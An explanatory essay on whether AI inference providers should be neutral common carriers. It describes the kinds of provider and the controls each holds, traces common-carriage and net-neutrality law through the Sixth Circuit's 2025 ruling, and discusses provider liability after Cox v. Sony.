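# Should AI inference providers be neutral carriers of model behavior?

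## What an inference provider does and what "neutral" could mean

An inference provider is a company that runs trained AI models and sells access to their output. Inference means running a model on a prompt to produce text or an image. Some providers trained the models they run, while others license them from their developers or download them from a public website. Many people who use AI never deal with an inference provider, because the maker of their tutoring app or coding tool buys inference from one.

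Inference providers commonly set a behavioral policy, which is a set of rules about what a model may output and what customers may do with it. They enforce these rules with refusals, filters, monitoring or termination of service. The rival idea is that a provider should act like a telephone company, which connects anyone who pays and does not interfere with the conversation. Lawyers call such a business a common carrier, and the law requires it to serve everyone on reasonable terms, without unjust discrimination. Whether inference providers should work this way depends a good deal on the provider and on what it would be neutral about.

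### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a travel app to plan a weekend in Lisbon. The application developer chooses a model and sends it the question, preceded by the developer's own instructions (the system prompt) and the earlier turns of the conversation. The developer can also set parameters such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. When the answer comes back, the developer decides how much of it the user sees.

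The app sends this package through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. The package may go straight to an inference provider or to a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the documentation for one such router, the router compares providers on actual price, speed, reliability and the quality of their tool calls, then picks one at random, with better providers more likely to be chosen. Two identical questions sent a minute apart can therefore run on different companies' machines. The customer can restrict the choice by naming acceptable providers, excluding others, or requiring a certain numerical precision or providers that store nothing.

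A router can also make changes that the customer never sees. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial routers. They sent questions that different models answer in recognizably different ways, and held 25-turn conversations in which the user states a preference, changes it, and later asks the model to recall it. They found silent model swaps, lost memory of earlier turns, and charges that differed from the published prices.

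Next the inference provider receives the request. It may screen the prompt, add its own system prompt, and decide whether to keep a record. Then it runs the model. A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that the model developer fixed in training. The provider's software uses the weights and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It then draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Even if the model developer has no part in the sale, it still influences this step, because its training shaped which requests the model tends to decline.

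The chips are at the bottom, in a data center that may belong to yet another company. The data center's owner controls the power, the network and the account, and usually sees nothing of what happens in Lisbon.

### Four kinds of provider and their levers

A provider can act on model behavior in six ways. It can refuse a customer, refuse to offer a model, filter inputs or outputs, monitor use and report it, alter the model, or end service. How many of these a company can do depends on where it sits between the model and the user.

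A developer that serves its own closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, holds all six. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access this way. If Anthropic dislikes how Claude answers some class of question, it can retrain Claude, which nobody further along the path can do.

A cloud company that sells other developers' models comes close. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may keep classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic that long, with some exceptions for eligible customers, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. It may block and report images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or ignores its questions. AWS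 adds each model developer's use policy to its own protections, so one request can fall under two companies' rules. Despite these controls, AWS makes the customer responsible for the content generated.

The company that sells a model does not always operate it. A customer can buy Claude from Microsoft and pay through its Azure cloud, but Anthropic operates the service, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Even for the Claude models that run on Microsoft's infrastructure, Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review. On Bedrock, AWS does not share the content it retains with the model's developer. Which company can read a customer's flagged prompts therefore depends on where the customer bought the model.

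The third kind is an independent host of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Like the others, this host can filter, monitor and refuse requests, but it can also alter the weights, since it has them. Hosts vary widely in what data they keep. OpenRouter sorts the hosts it works with into those that store nothing after processing, those that may keep prompts but only to prevent abuse, and those that keep data longer and may train on it. A host that stores nothing can still filter a request as it arrives, but it cannot later review what a suspicious customer sent.

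Most of these controls already exist as products. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules at the point of inference, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and judged that fifteen use technology already in commercial production. Google, for instance, keeps abuse-monitoring records for 90 days as standard. The rating measures only whether the technology exists. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a state-level actor that runs the model itself, and noted that fine-tuning (further training by someone else) removes the safeguards built into a model but leaves a platform's external controls in place. The ratings are also largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

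The fourth kind of company rents out bare hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls such firms compute providers and excludes sellers of ready-made model access from the term. According to the paper, a compute provider can easily close an account using the information it ordinarily has. With the same information, it can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate how much computing a customer used. But it cannot act against a particular model, or against dangerous behavior by one, without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

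In its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, promises not to access the data Meta processes on its machines except to provide the service or as the law requires. CoreWeave accepts no duty to assess that data, and Meta takes sole responsibility for moderating it. The contract also incorporates CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021), which lets CoreWeave block traffic or end service over illegal, fraudulent or harassing content but doesn't oblige it to investigate anything. CoreWeave therefore has broad powers on paper but limited means of knowing when to use them. A hardware company in this position will mostly learn of abuse from a complaint, a newspaper or a court, and can then act only against the customer's whole account.

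| Lever | Developer of a closed model | Cloud selling others' models | Independent open-weight host | Bare-hardware landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it learns what the customer runs |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not without access to customer data |
| Monitor and report | Yes | Yes, unless the developer operates the service | Yes, within its retention policy | Account and hardware use only |
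| Alter the model | Yes, by retraining | Mostly settings and added prompts | Yes, including the weights | No |
| End service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the whole account |

### Three senses of "neutral"

People who call for neutral providers can mean at least three things, and a company may satisfy one while failing another.

A provider is neutral toward customers if it serves similarly situated customers on the same terms. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes that Congress write this kind of neutrality into law. Its draft statute would bar companies that offer AI models from discriminating unjustly in price, speed, access or reliability, including in favor of businesses they own or invest in. The statute would still allow different tiers of service at different prices, as well as action against fraud, illegal activity and security threats. It also appears to allow a provider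 to ban a lawful use, as long as the ban applies to every customer.

Whether a provider is neutral can depend on which customers count as "similarly situated". Microsoft applies its content filter to all the models Azure sells directly, except audio models, but customers can ask for modified filters or monitoring only if a Microsoft account team manages them or they belong to an eligible program. A small firm that meets neither condition cannot apply, even if it has the same need as a large firm that can. The large firm may be easier to vet, in which case the two are not similarly situated, or the only relevant difference may be that it spends more.

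Neutrality can also apply to content, meaning that the provider does not choose among lawful uses or outputs. A provider can block child sexual abuse images and still be neutral in this sense, because the images are illegal. Microsoft departs from content neutrality with the default filter it puts on many of the models in its catalog. The filter screens text for hate, self-harm, sex and violence at medium severity and above, and much lawful writing falls into those categories.

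Finally, a provider may be faithful to the model, serving it as its developer released it and disclosing any changes. A host that charges everyone the same price and blocks nothing lawful is neutral toward customers and content, but it still cheats its customers if it secretly answers one request in ten with a cheaper model.

Customers can sometimes detect when a provider has substituted another model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for open-weight models that needs only the returned text and a copy of the weights. For each answer, the auditor measures every token's surprisal, or how improbable it is under the genuine model, subtracts the expected surprisal, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation. The auditor fits a single temperature to the whole batch, so that honest differences in settings do not look like fraud, and then counts the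 answers that score above 3. With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, the test detected substitution in one in ten answers at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. It did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, catching that swap at most 7 percent of the time on longer answers.

An honest host can serve a model unfaithfully by accident. When users of the open-weight Kimi models complained of odd test scores, the developer traced many of the cases to wrongly set parameters. It then found widespread differences between its own service and outside hosts, as Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recounts.

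### Where the telephone comparison breaks down

A telephone company carries speech that a caller composed, and it has done its job if the speech arrives unchanged. An inference provider has no original answer to compare its output with, because its machines compute the answer token by token after the request arrives. This makes it hard for the provider to claim that it only passed the answer on.

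Even a scrupulous provider cannot deliver model output unaffected by configuration, because someone has to choose the temperature, numerical precision and serving software. Mei and colleagues examined 37 endpoints (points of access, each run by a host) for two open-weight models. Eight ran the weights at a coarse four-bit precision, six ignored the temperature the customer requested, and two added a system prompt. Their test for model substitution flagged one host that openly adds such a prompt in 79 percent of audits on short answers and 99 percent on long ones, because a few lines of instruction had changed its output enough to resemble a different model's.

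A decent reply is that the provider may have chosen neither the prompt nor the weights. A host that runs a published model at the developer's recommended settings is much like a hall that owns a player piano and produces music it didn't compose. The host does the arithmetic, but the content comes from the customer who wrote the prompt and the company that trained the model, with some randomness from sampling.

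The reply fits a company that only rents out hardware almost perfectly, and one that hosts open-weight models unaltered quite well. A cloud company can use it only in part, because it chose the models in its catalog and set the filters. A developer that serves its own closed model cannot use it at all, because it made the weights. Authorship also does not settle what a provider should do about abuse it can see. Unlike a telephone exchange, an inference provider ordinarily has to handle the prompt in readable form to compute an answer. The exception is private inference, which runs on hardware that hides prompts even from the provider. A host that wrote none of the output may therefore still be the company best placed to notice that a customer is using its service to defraud pensioners.

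### What to ask of each case

Disputes over carriers, hosts and models differ in almost every detail, but the same questions apply to all of them. One is whether a refusal or a filter prevented harm, or whether the customer moved to another company within days and continued as before. Another is who, if anyone, was held responsible for the harm. The user, the application developer, the provider and the model developer can each blame another, and contracts like those of AWS and CoreWeave shift responsibility toward the customer in advance.

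The power to cut off fraudsters also lets a company cut off rivals or unpopular speakers. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing, offer models and control applications. When one of them ends a customer's service on safety grounds, that customer may also be a competitor.

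## Common carriage and net neutrality, from the telegraph to 2025

From the Middle Ages on, English courts required certain trades to serve anyone who could pay, including ferries, inns, gristmills and the blacksmiths who shod travelers' horses. Without such a duty, a local lord could order the ferry operator to favor the lord's crop over a neighbor's, according to Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024), an essay by a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator. In *Jackson v. Rogers* (1683), a court held that a customer could sue a carrier for refusing his goods, just as a guest could sue an innkeeper for refusing him a room. The jurist Matthew Hale extended the duty to wharves and cranes, which he considered "affected with a public interest". His argument entered English case law in *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), as AEI's *Should Platforms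 Be Treated as Common Carriers?* recounts.

The duty always had exceptions, and Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* collects many of them. An innkeeper could refuse a guest if the house was full or the guest would not pay. A carrier could refuse goods that would expose it to extraordinary danger. In 1835 the American judge Joseph Story wrote that a steamboat could turn away a known thief before he had stolen anything on board, because the crew could fairly guess what he had come to do. Two years later another court let an innkeeper bar a stagecoach driver with a record of fights. But Bruce Wyman, who surveyed the cases in the early twentieth century, concluded that a carrier could not exclude people merely for being disagreeable, unmannerly or immoral.

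### From the telegraph to Carterfone

In 1846 Samuel Morse's new telegraph company promised in its bylaws to send messages in the order received, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, attributes the rule partly to Post Office practice and partly to a wish to curb speculators who profited by getting news first. Government messages could go first in a public emergency. New York enacted a similar rule in 1848, with an exception for newspapers, and Congress attached one to its subsidy for the transcontinental line in 1860. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to the telephone in 1879 by inserting "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph.

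The Communications Act of 1934 gathered these duties into federal law and created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce them. Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request and to charge just and reasonable rates. Section 202 forbids only unjust or unreasonable discrimination. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, describes the test that developed for Section 202. The complainant must show that the carrier gave two customers different terms for a similar service. The carrier can then defend the difference as reasonable. Under this test, courts have accepted customized packages for particular customers and let the FCC approve special telephone rates for the press.

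The best-known dispute about discrimination concerned equipment. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, forbade customers to attach other companies' devices to its lines. It even opposed the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. The FCC sided with AT&T, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. In its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on a device that linked mobile radios to the telephone network, and it later let customers attach anything that did not harm the network. Ramzanali credits the decision with making room for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem.

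Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, reports that the number of telephone equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. *Carterfone* was decided during that period, so the count alone does not show how much of the growth the decision caused. Lawrence argues more broadly that AT&T used its control of the lines to hold back a market where competition would otherwise have been easy, and that developers of large AI models could do the same to applications built on their models.

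Common carriers could still refuse to serve customers who used the service for crime. Courts widely agreed that telephone companies could cut off illegal bookmakers, and a federal statute requires them to do so when law enforcement gives notice. In 1949 a federal court in Washington said that a company could refuse service because a customer used the telephone for crime, but not because of the customer's bad character. Courts disagreed about how much suspicion a company needed, and about defamation. One appeals court found in 1940 that telegraph companies had an implied duty to transmit defamatory messages, while other courts held companies liable for knowingly sending them. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court took up the separate question of whether a carrier is liable for its customers' wrongs.

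Sitaraman also discusses *Hoover v. McChesney*, in which the Postmaster General had stopped all mail to a man he accused of running an illegal lottery. The court accepted that Congress could keep fraudulent letters out of the mail, but held that cutting the man off entirely deprived him of property without due process. An inference provider that can filter requests can either block particular requests or cut a customer off, while a company that only rents out hardware can only cut the customer off.

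### Four tests for who is a carrier

Courts and scholars have proposed several tests for whether common carriage duties apply to a new kind of business. Yoo (2018), in *Common Carriage's Domain*, finds fault with all the leading ones.

The most common test of carrier status is whether a company holds itself out as serving everyone. In two 1976 rulings, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, defined a carrier as a business that undertakes "to carry for all people indifferently". A business that decides case by case whether to deal, and on what terms, is not a carrier. Yoo objects that a company can escape the duty to serve everyone by announcing that it does not do so. Reid finds the test circular, because a company that serves all comers is a carrier and must not discriminate, but once it discriminates it is no longer a carrier and may keep discriminating.

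Terms of service make the test harder to apply. Judge Andrew Oldham, in a 2022 case about a Texas social media law, reasoned that platforms serve the public because they offer everyone the same terms. Another appeals court, in a case about a Florida law, concluded the opposite because platforms use those terms to make individual decisions about what to publish. Sitaraman's history supports Oldham on this narrow point. Nineteenth-century carriers also set rules for their customers, and courts let them enforce reasonable ones but still held them to the duty to serve.

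A second test is market power. It is a good reason to impose a duty to serve, since a customer refused by a monopolist has nowhere else to go. But the test describes the law poorly. Taxis, trucks and inns were carriers despite having competitors, and Reid lists concentrated industries, including eyeglasses and candy, that nobody treats as carriers.

The public importance test, which descends from Hale, was even less successful. In 1934 the Supreme Court gave up trying to define which businesses were "affected with a public interest", because almost any business could qualify.

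The last test is whether the legislature has chosen to treat an industry's companies as common carriers. Congress did so for railroads in 1887, oil pipelines in 1906, and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. In 1934 it expressly excluded broadcasters. This test rests on no theory, but it predicts better than the other three who has had to follow the rules.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications from information services. Telecommunications means transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", and a company that sells this to the public is a carrier. An information service offers capabilities that include generating, storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information, and the FCC may not treat a company that offers one as a carrier. The long fight over net neutrality centered on which definition applies to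 internet access.

### The FCC's orders of 2015, 2017 and 2024

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet service provider (ISP) should not favor or hinder particular websites and applications. The FCC first tried to enforce it in 2008, after finding that Comcast was slowing BitTorrent, a file-sharing service. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2010 that the agency lacked the authority. The FCC then wrote formal rules, and in 2014 the same court threw out most of them because they imposed carrier duties on companies that the FCC had not classified as carriers.

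The 2015 order therefore classified ISPs as carriers and barred them from blocking or throttling (slowing) lawful content, applications or services. It also barred them from giving some traffic a faster path in return for payment or to benefit an affiliate. A catch-all rule prohibited other unreasonable interference between users and the services they wanted to reach. The bans did not protect illegal material, so ISPs could still act against child sexual abuse images or copyright infringement. They could also give precedence to emergency calls.

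The main exception was "reasonable network management", which covered practices with a technical rather than a commercial purpose. An ISP could slow heavy traffic during congestion or block an attack on its network, but it could not slow a video service because the ISP sold a competing one. The FCC chose to judge practices case by case rather than draw up a detailed list. The exception did not cover paid priority, which the agency considered a business practice.

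In December 2017 the FCC, under a new administration, voted to return ISPs to the information-service category and repeal the bans. In 2024, after another change of administration, it classified them as carriers again and restored rules much like those of 2015. It declined to use most of its other powers over carriers, including the power to set prices.

The evidence on what the rules achieved varies in quality. The Brookings essay cites Free Press, a group that campaigns for net neutrality, which reported that investment by publicly traded ISPs rose under the 2015 rules and fell after the repeal. That weakens the industry's claim that the rules would stifle investment, but, as the essay concedes, many other things affect how much a cable company spends. The essay has better evidence of discrimination. University researchers found in 2019 that wireless carriers were slowing certain video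 services around the clock, even when the network wasn't busy. After the repeal, Sprint slowed traffic to Skype, which competed with its own calling service.

### The Sixth Circuit's ruling, and what the states kept

The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals ended the federal rules on January 2, 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*. The judges first had to decide how much weight to give the FCC's reading of the 1996 act. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had deferred to any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, which allowed the D.C. Circuit to uphold both the 2015 order and its repeal. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, so the three Sixth Circuit judges looked for the best reading themselves.

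The judges relied on the words "offering of a capability" in the definition of an information service. They reasoned that a company meets that definition if it gives customers the ability to retrieve information, even if it doesn't store or process the information itself. By that reasoning, an ISP offers an information service because it lets customers retrieve films from Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that a telephone company would then offer one too, since a caller retrieves information from whoever answers. The court replied that "information" in the act means recorded information, such as data on a computer, whereas a telephone company transmits speech as the speaker produces it. The judges also cited the act's stated preference for a lightly regulated internet and the FCC's consistent position before 2015.

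The Sixth Circuit based its decision on the wording of a statute and did not rule on whether net neutrality is beneficial. It also did not address the argument that so large a question needs clearer authorization from Congress, as Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* points out. Congress could reverse the outcome by amending the statute. Until it does, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

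For inference providers, the most important part of the case is that the parties agreed that online services are information services. The FCC had classified them that way, and its examples included cloud computing and machine learning. An inference provider fits the definition of an information service much better than an ISP does, because its whole business is generating and transforming information. Even if the FCC had won, it could not have used the 1996 act to make Anthropic or AWS a common carrier.

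State net neutrality laws stayed in effect after the ruling, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported. California's statute closely follows the 2015 order. ISPs sued to block it, lost, and have complied. The appeals court that let California enforce its law reasoned in 2022 that the FCC could not stop states from regulating a service after giving up its own authority over it. But these laws govern access to the internet, not the services a customer reaches through it. They can stop an ISP from blocking a chatbot's website, but they don't help a user whom the chatbot's owner has banned.

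Older state laws may reach further. Reid describes a suit in which the Republican National Committee invoked a telegraph-era California statute against Gmail's spam filter. In 2022, an Ohio court let the state pursue its claim that Google Search is a common carrier. Neither example shows that such claims succeed, but an attorney general could try the same approach against an inference provider.

### Carriers that edit

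A carriage law forces a company to transmit speech it would rather not carry, which raises a free speech problem under the First Amendment. Telephone companies seldom made this objection, since nobody takes a caller's words for the company's opinion. ISPs did make it in *USTelecom v. FCC*. A D.C. Circuit panel upheld the 2015 order in 2016, and the full court declined to rehear the case in 2017. Two of the judges wrote opposing opinions about ISPs' editorial discretion.

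Judge Sri Srinivasan, who agreed with the refusal, argued that the order bound only ISPs that offered customers a "neutral, indiscriminate pathway" to the internet. An ISP that clearly advertised a filtered service, such as one limited to family-friendly sites, would fall outside the rules and keep its editorial freedom. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, replied that this made neutrality optional and reduced the rules to a ban on false advertising. He thought the rules violated the ISPs' First Amendment rights.

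Kavanaugh was right that Srinivasan's reading let an ISP avoid the rules by announcing that it filters, although Reid notes that no ISP had shown any interest in doing so. Customers expect to reach the whole internet, and an ISP that curated its service might also lose its protection under copyright law. An inference provider risks much less by announcing that it filters. Many already do, and some customers choose them for that reason.

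The Supreme Court considered platforms that openly select speech in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which combined challenges to Texas and Florida laws restricting how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court struck down neither law and sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts in a curated feed, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views. The majority did not decide how this principle applies to feeds that respond only to a user's behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI model to determine which posts are hateful.

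A developer that trains its model to avoid partisan argument could claim the protection that *Moody* gives to curated feeds. The claim is plausible for a chatbot offered under the developer's own brand, but less plausible when a customer uses the same model to sort invoices. The precedent is an imperfect fit in either case, because a feed arranges posts that people have written, while a model composes new text.

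Without a statute requiring carriage, a customer who is refused service has little legal basis for a challenge. *Who Do You Sue?* reports that speakers who sued platforms to restore their posts consistently lost.

### How much the label settles

Reid thinks that people who argue about whether a company "is" a common carrier usually treat three questions as one: which companies a law covers (classification), what the law requires of them, and whether the First Amendment permits that requirement for that kind of company. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, proving that a search engine is a carrier does not settle whether it must list results in the order websites were created, as a telegraph clerk sent messages in the order he received them.

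Reid uses a hypothetical about discrimination against dog owners to show how much depends on context. If the only ISP in town refuses to connect them, they lose internet access. If a forum for cat lovers bans pictures of dogs, they can start their own forum. A rule against such discrimination makes sense for the ISP but would be absurd for the forum, although both have discriminated against the same people.

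The 2015 order would be just as hard to apply to inference. Providers routinely cap how much a customer can use a model each minute, and some charge more for faster answers. A regulator would have to decide whether these practices count as throttling and paid priority or as ordinary pricing. The railroad cases would support treating them as ordinary pricing, since the Supreme Court accepted in 1892 that a carrier could offer different classes of service. Even after classifying providers as common carriers, the regulator would still have to choose which precedent to follow.

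Sitaraman offers the best reply. He argues that American law has a consistent tradition of "reasonable deplatforming" in inns, the mail, railroads, energy and banking. Companies in each field had a duty to serve but could exclude people for similar reasons: the customer had not paid, the system was full, or the customer would damage the service or hurt someone. On this view, the variety that troubles Reid is mostly in the details. The main questions are who writes the rules for exclusion and whether people who lose service get notice and a chance to appeal.

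The two positions are closer than they look. Sitaraman shows that a legislature would have precedents for a duty to serve, and that such a duty still allows companies to exclude people. He does not show that the historical grounds for exclusion are the right ones. The recurring grounds once included public morality and race, which he treats as a warning. The reply does not undercut Reid's main practical advice, which is to decide what harm a rule should prevent, and which companies cause it, before borrowing a rule from the telegraph.

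### The tests applied to inference providers

The four kinds of provider are hard to rank by how closely they resemble a telephone company, because a provider that does well on one test often does badly on another.

| Test | Developer of a closed model | Cloud selling others' models | Independent open-weight host | Bare-hardware landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds itself out to all | Disputed: open sign-up, but bans some lawful uses | Disputed: open sign-up, but special terms for some large customers | Usually, if it has posted prices and few content rules | Yes for posted rentals, no for negotiated contracts |
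| Has market power | Strongest case, for the most capable models | Some, through its data centers and catalog | Little | Depends on the supply of chips |
| Named as a carrier by Congress | No | No | No | No |
| Transmits information unchanged | No | No | No | No, it supplies computing |

The table omits public importance because it does not distinguish between the four. Anyone who thinks AI is vital to the economy will think the chips are vital as well as the models.

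Independent hosts of open-weight models come closest to holding themselves out to serve everyone, since they often accept any customer with a payment card. But they have the least market power, because customers can usually find the same model elsewhere. A duty to serve would add little for customers who can change hosts in an afternoon.

By contrast, nobody else can supply a leading closed model without its developer's permission, so a refusal by that developer does the most harm. Lawrence expects the cost of training to keep such developers few, although he notes that telephony, with similar costs, came to support several competing networks. The lack of alternative suppliers makes the economic argument for a duty strong, and is why Ramzanali wants Congress to consider a nondiscrimination rule for model providers. But of the four, the developer is also the least like a conduit and would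 have the best First Amendment defense.

A company that rents out only hardware looks most like a conduit, but it can still fail the holding-out test. CoreWeave serves Meta under a negotiated contract, and the D.C. Circuit said a common carrier does not negotiate individual deals. A company that rents chips by the hour at posted prices would be a better candidate for common carriage. Its free-speech defense would be weak, since supplying electricity and processors expresses nothing.

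A cloud company that sells other developers' models falls in between in nearly every respect. Its choice of models and filters supports some claim to editorial judgment. If it also sells its own models or applications, it has an incentive to favor them over its competitors' products.

Yoo asks the more practical question of whether common carriage would work. He finds that it works best when the product is a commodity, the connections to other products are simple, the technology is uniform and stable, the network is fully built, and demand is steady. A published model served through a standard interface arguably meets the first two conditions. Inference as a whole currently fails the other three, with new models arriving every few months and data centers still going up. A regulator would struggle to define equal service before the product changed.

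If a legislature required AI providers to act as common carriers, they could still turn away fraudsters and people who do not pay, and block illegal images. The difficult requests are lawful but dangerous ones, such as detailed questions about how to make a pathogen spread more easily. A provider might have to answer these under rules like those of 2015, which protected all lawful content and made exceptions mainly for technical measures. Older cases let carriers refuse cargo that posed extraordinary danger, so under them a provider could probably refuse to help with a biological weapon. But a ban on lawful erotica would look more like the exclusions for immorality that Wyman thought courts would reject.

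## When a carrier answers for its customers, as decided in Cox v. Sony

In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record labels sent Cox Communications, an American ISP, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing songs illegally. A contractor for the labels had found the files on BitTorrent and recorded the internet address of each connection offering them. Cox responded with a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite requests and could end in termination. In those two years it closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

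The labels sued, and a jury awarded them just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in all. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement by continuing to serve households it expected to infringe again. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding.

### Why knowledge was not enough

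Under American copyright law, a company can be liable for someone else's infringement in two ways. Vicarious liability applies if the company could control the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, even if the company didn't know about it. Contributory liability requires fault, and for more than fifty years appeals courts had found enough fault if a company knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

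Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, replaced that test with a narrower one. A provider is now contributorily liable only if it intended its customers to infringe, and a copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced infringement by encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service was "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

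Both routes come from earlier cases. In 1984 the Court cleared Sony, then the defendant, of liability for its Betamax video recorder because people could use the machine lawfully, for instance to watch a broadcast later. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, which had promoted its file-sharing software as a tool for infringement. Cox had not promoted its service that way. It sold internet access, which has many lawful uses, and Thomas counted its warnings and terminations in its favor.

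Ochoa complains that Thomas asserted this rule rather than arguing for it, since neither earlier case had held that these were the only two routes to liability. He also thinks Thomas overlooked a difference between products and services. Sony had no further contact with a video recorder after selling it, but an ISP deals with its subscribers every month and can stop serving one who infringes. An inference provider also has ongoing dealings with its customers and can stop serving one who infringes.

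### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives ISPs a safe harbor from liability if they adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sotomayor argued that the majority had made this safe harbor obsolete, because ISPs no longer face a realistic threat of liability "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defenses, and that under its own terms, failing to qualify for one does not count against a company.

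That answers the point about the statute but not the one about incentives. The decision removed most of the legal risk of ignoring infringement, though Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, insists that the Court did not tell ISPs to ignore it. The Supreme Court also set aside a similar judgment against another ISP, Grande, which in July asked the appeals court to rule in its favor. Van der Sar, in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, reports that a third ISP, RCN, says it is the defendant in the last major-label suit of this kind. According to Band (2026), in *Cox v. Sony*, the head of the US Copyright Office has suggested that Congress may need to correct the decision.

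It is unclear how much the old threat of liability achieved, since Cox closed only 32 accounts while it was in force. Ochoa also expects companies that store users' files to keep removing them on request. These companies can be directly or vicariously liable even if they don't intend to infringe, and the safe harbor protects them from those claims too.

Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted infringement. Under that test, a court can sometimes infer intent if a company knew that its help was substantially certain to lead to a wrong. Cox would not have been liable under it because it knew only which connection someone had used. The infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, and some connections served whole universities or smaller ISPs.

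Many inference providers would find it harder to claim they didn't know what their customers were doing. They tie each request to an account, and those that keep logs can read what the customer asked for. A provider whose logs show one person repeatedly extracting chapters of a novel knows much more than Cox did. If the account belongs to an application developer with thousands of users, the provider is closer to Cox's position.

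### Taamneh and the European categories

Sotomayor drew her account of aiding and abetting from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which also concerned passive services but not copyright. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, whose platforms the group had used to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Thomas wrote that the companies had treated the group like any other user, and he compared them to telephone and email providers. The companies' algorithms recommended the group's videos the same way they recommended everything else. He left room for liability if a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods.

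An inference provider that runs the same model for everyone could claim the same indifference as the platforms in *Taamneh*. But if its model drafts the group's propaganda, the provider gives more substantial help than those platforms did by distributing propaganda the group had made, even if it doesn't know who is asking.

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers all illegal content and sets different conditions for different kinds of service. A "mere conduit", such as an ISP, is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or alter the information. A hosting service, which stores information that customers supply, loses its protection if it learns of specific illegal content and does not act quickly. National law then decides whether it is liable. Governments may not require either kind of company to monitor everything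 its customers do. A company does not lose its protection by looking for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

Inference fits poorly into both the conduit and host categories. A provider that computes an answer can hardly say it left the information unaltered, and the customer did not supply the answer for storage. The American safe harbor for conduits also requires that content pass through unmodified. A company that rents out hardware or stores weights a customer uploaded has a better claim to be a host.

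### When the provider's machines make the copy

*Cox* dealt with copying by subscribers. An inference provider's own machines produce the text or image, so a copyright owner can accuse the provider of direct infringement, which does not require intent.

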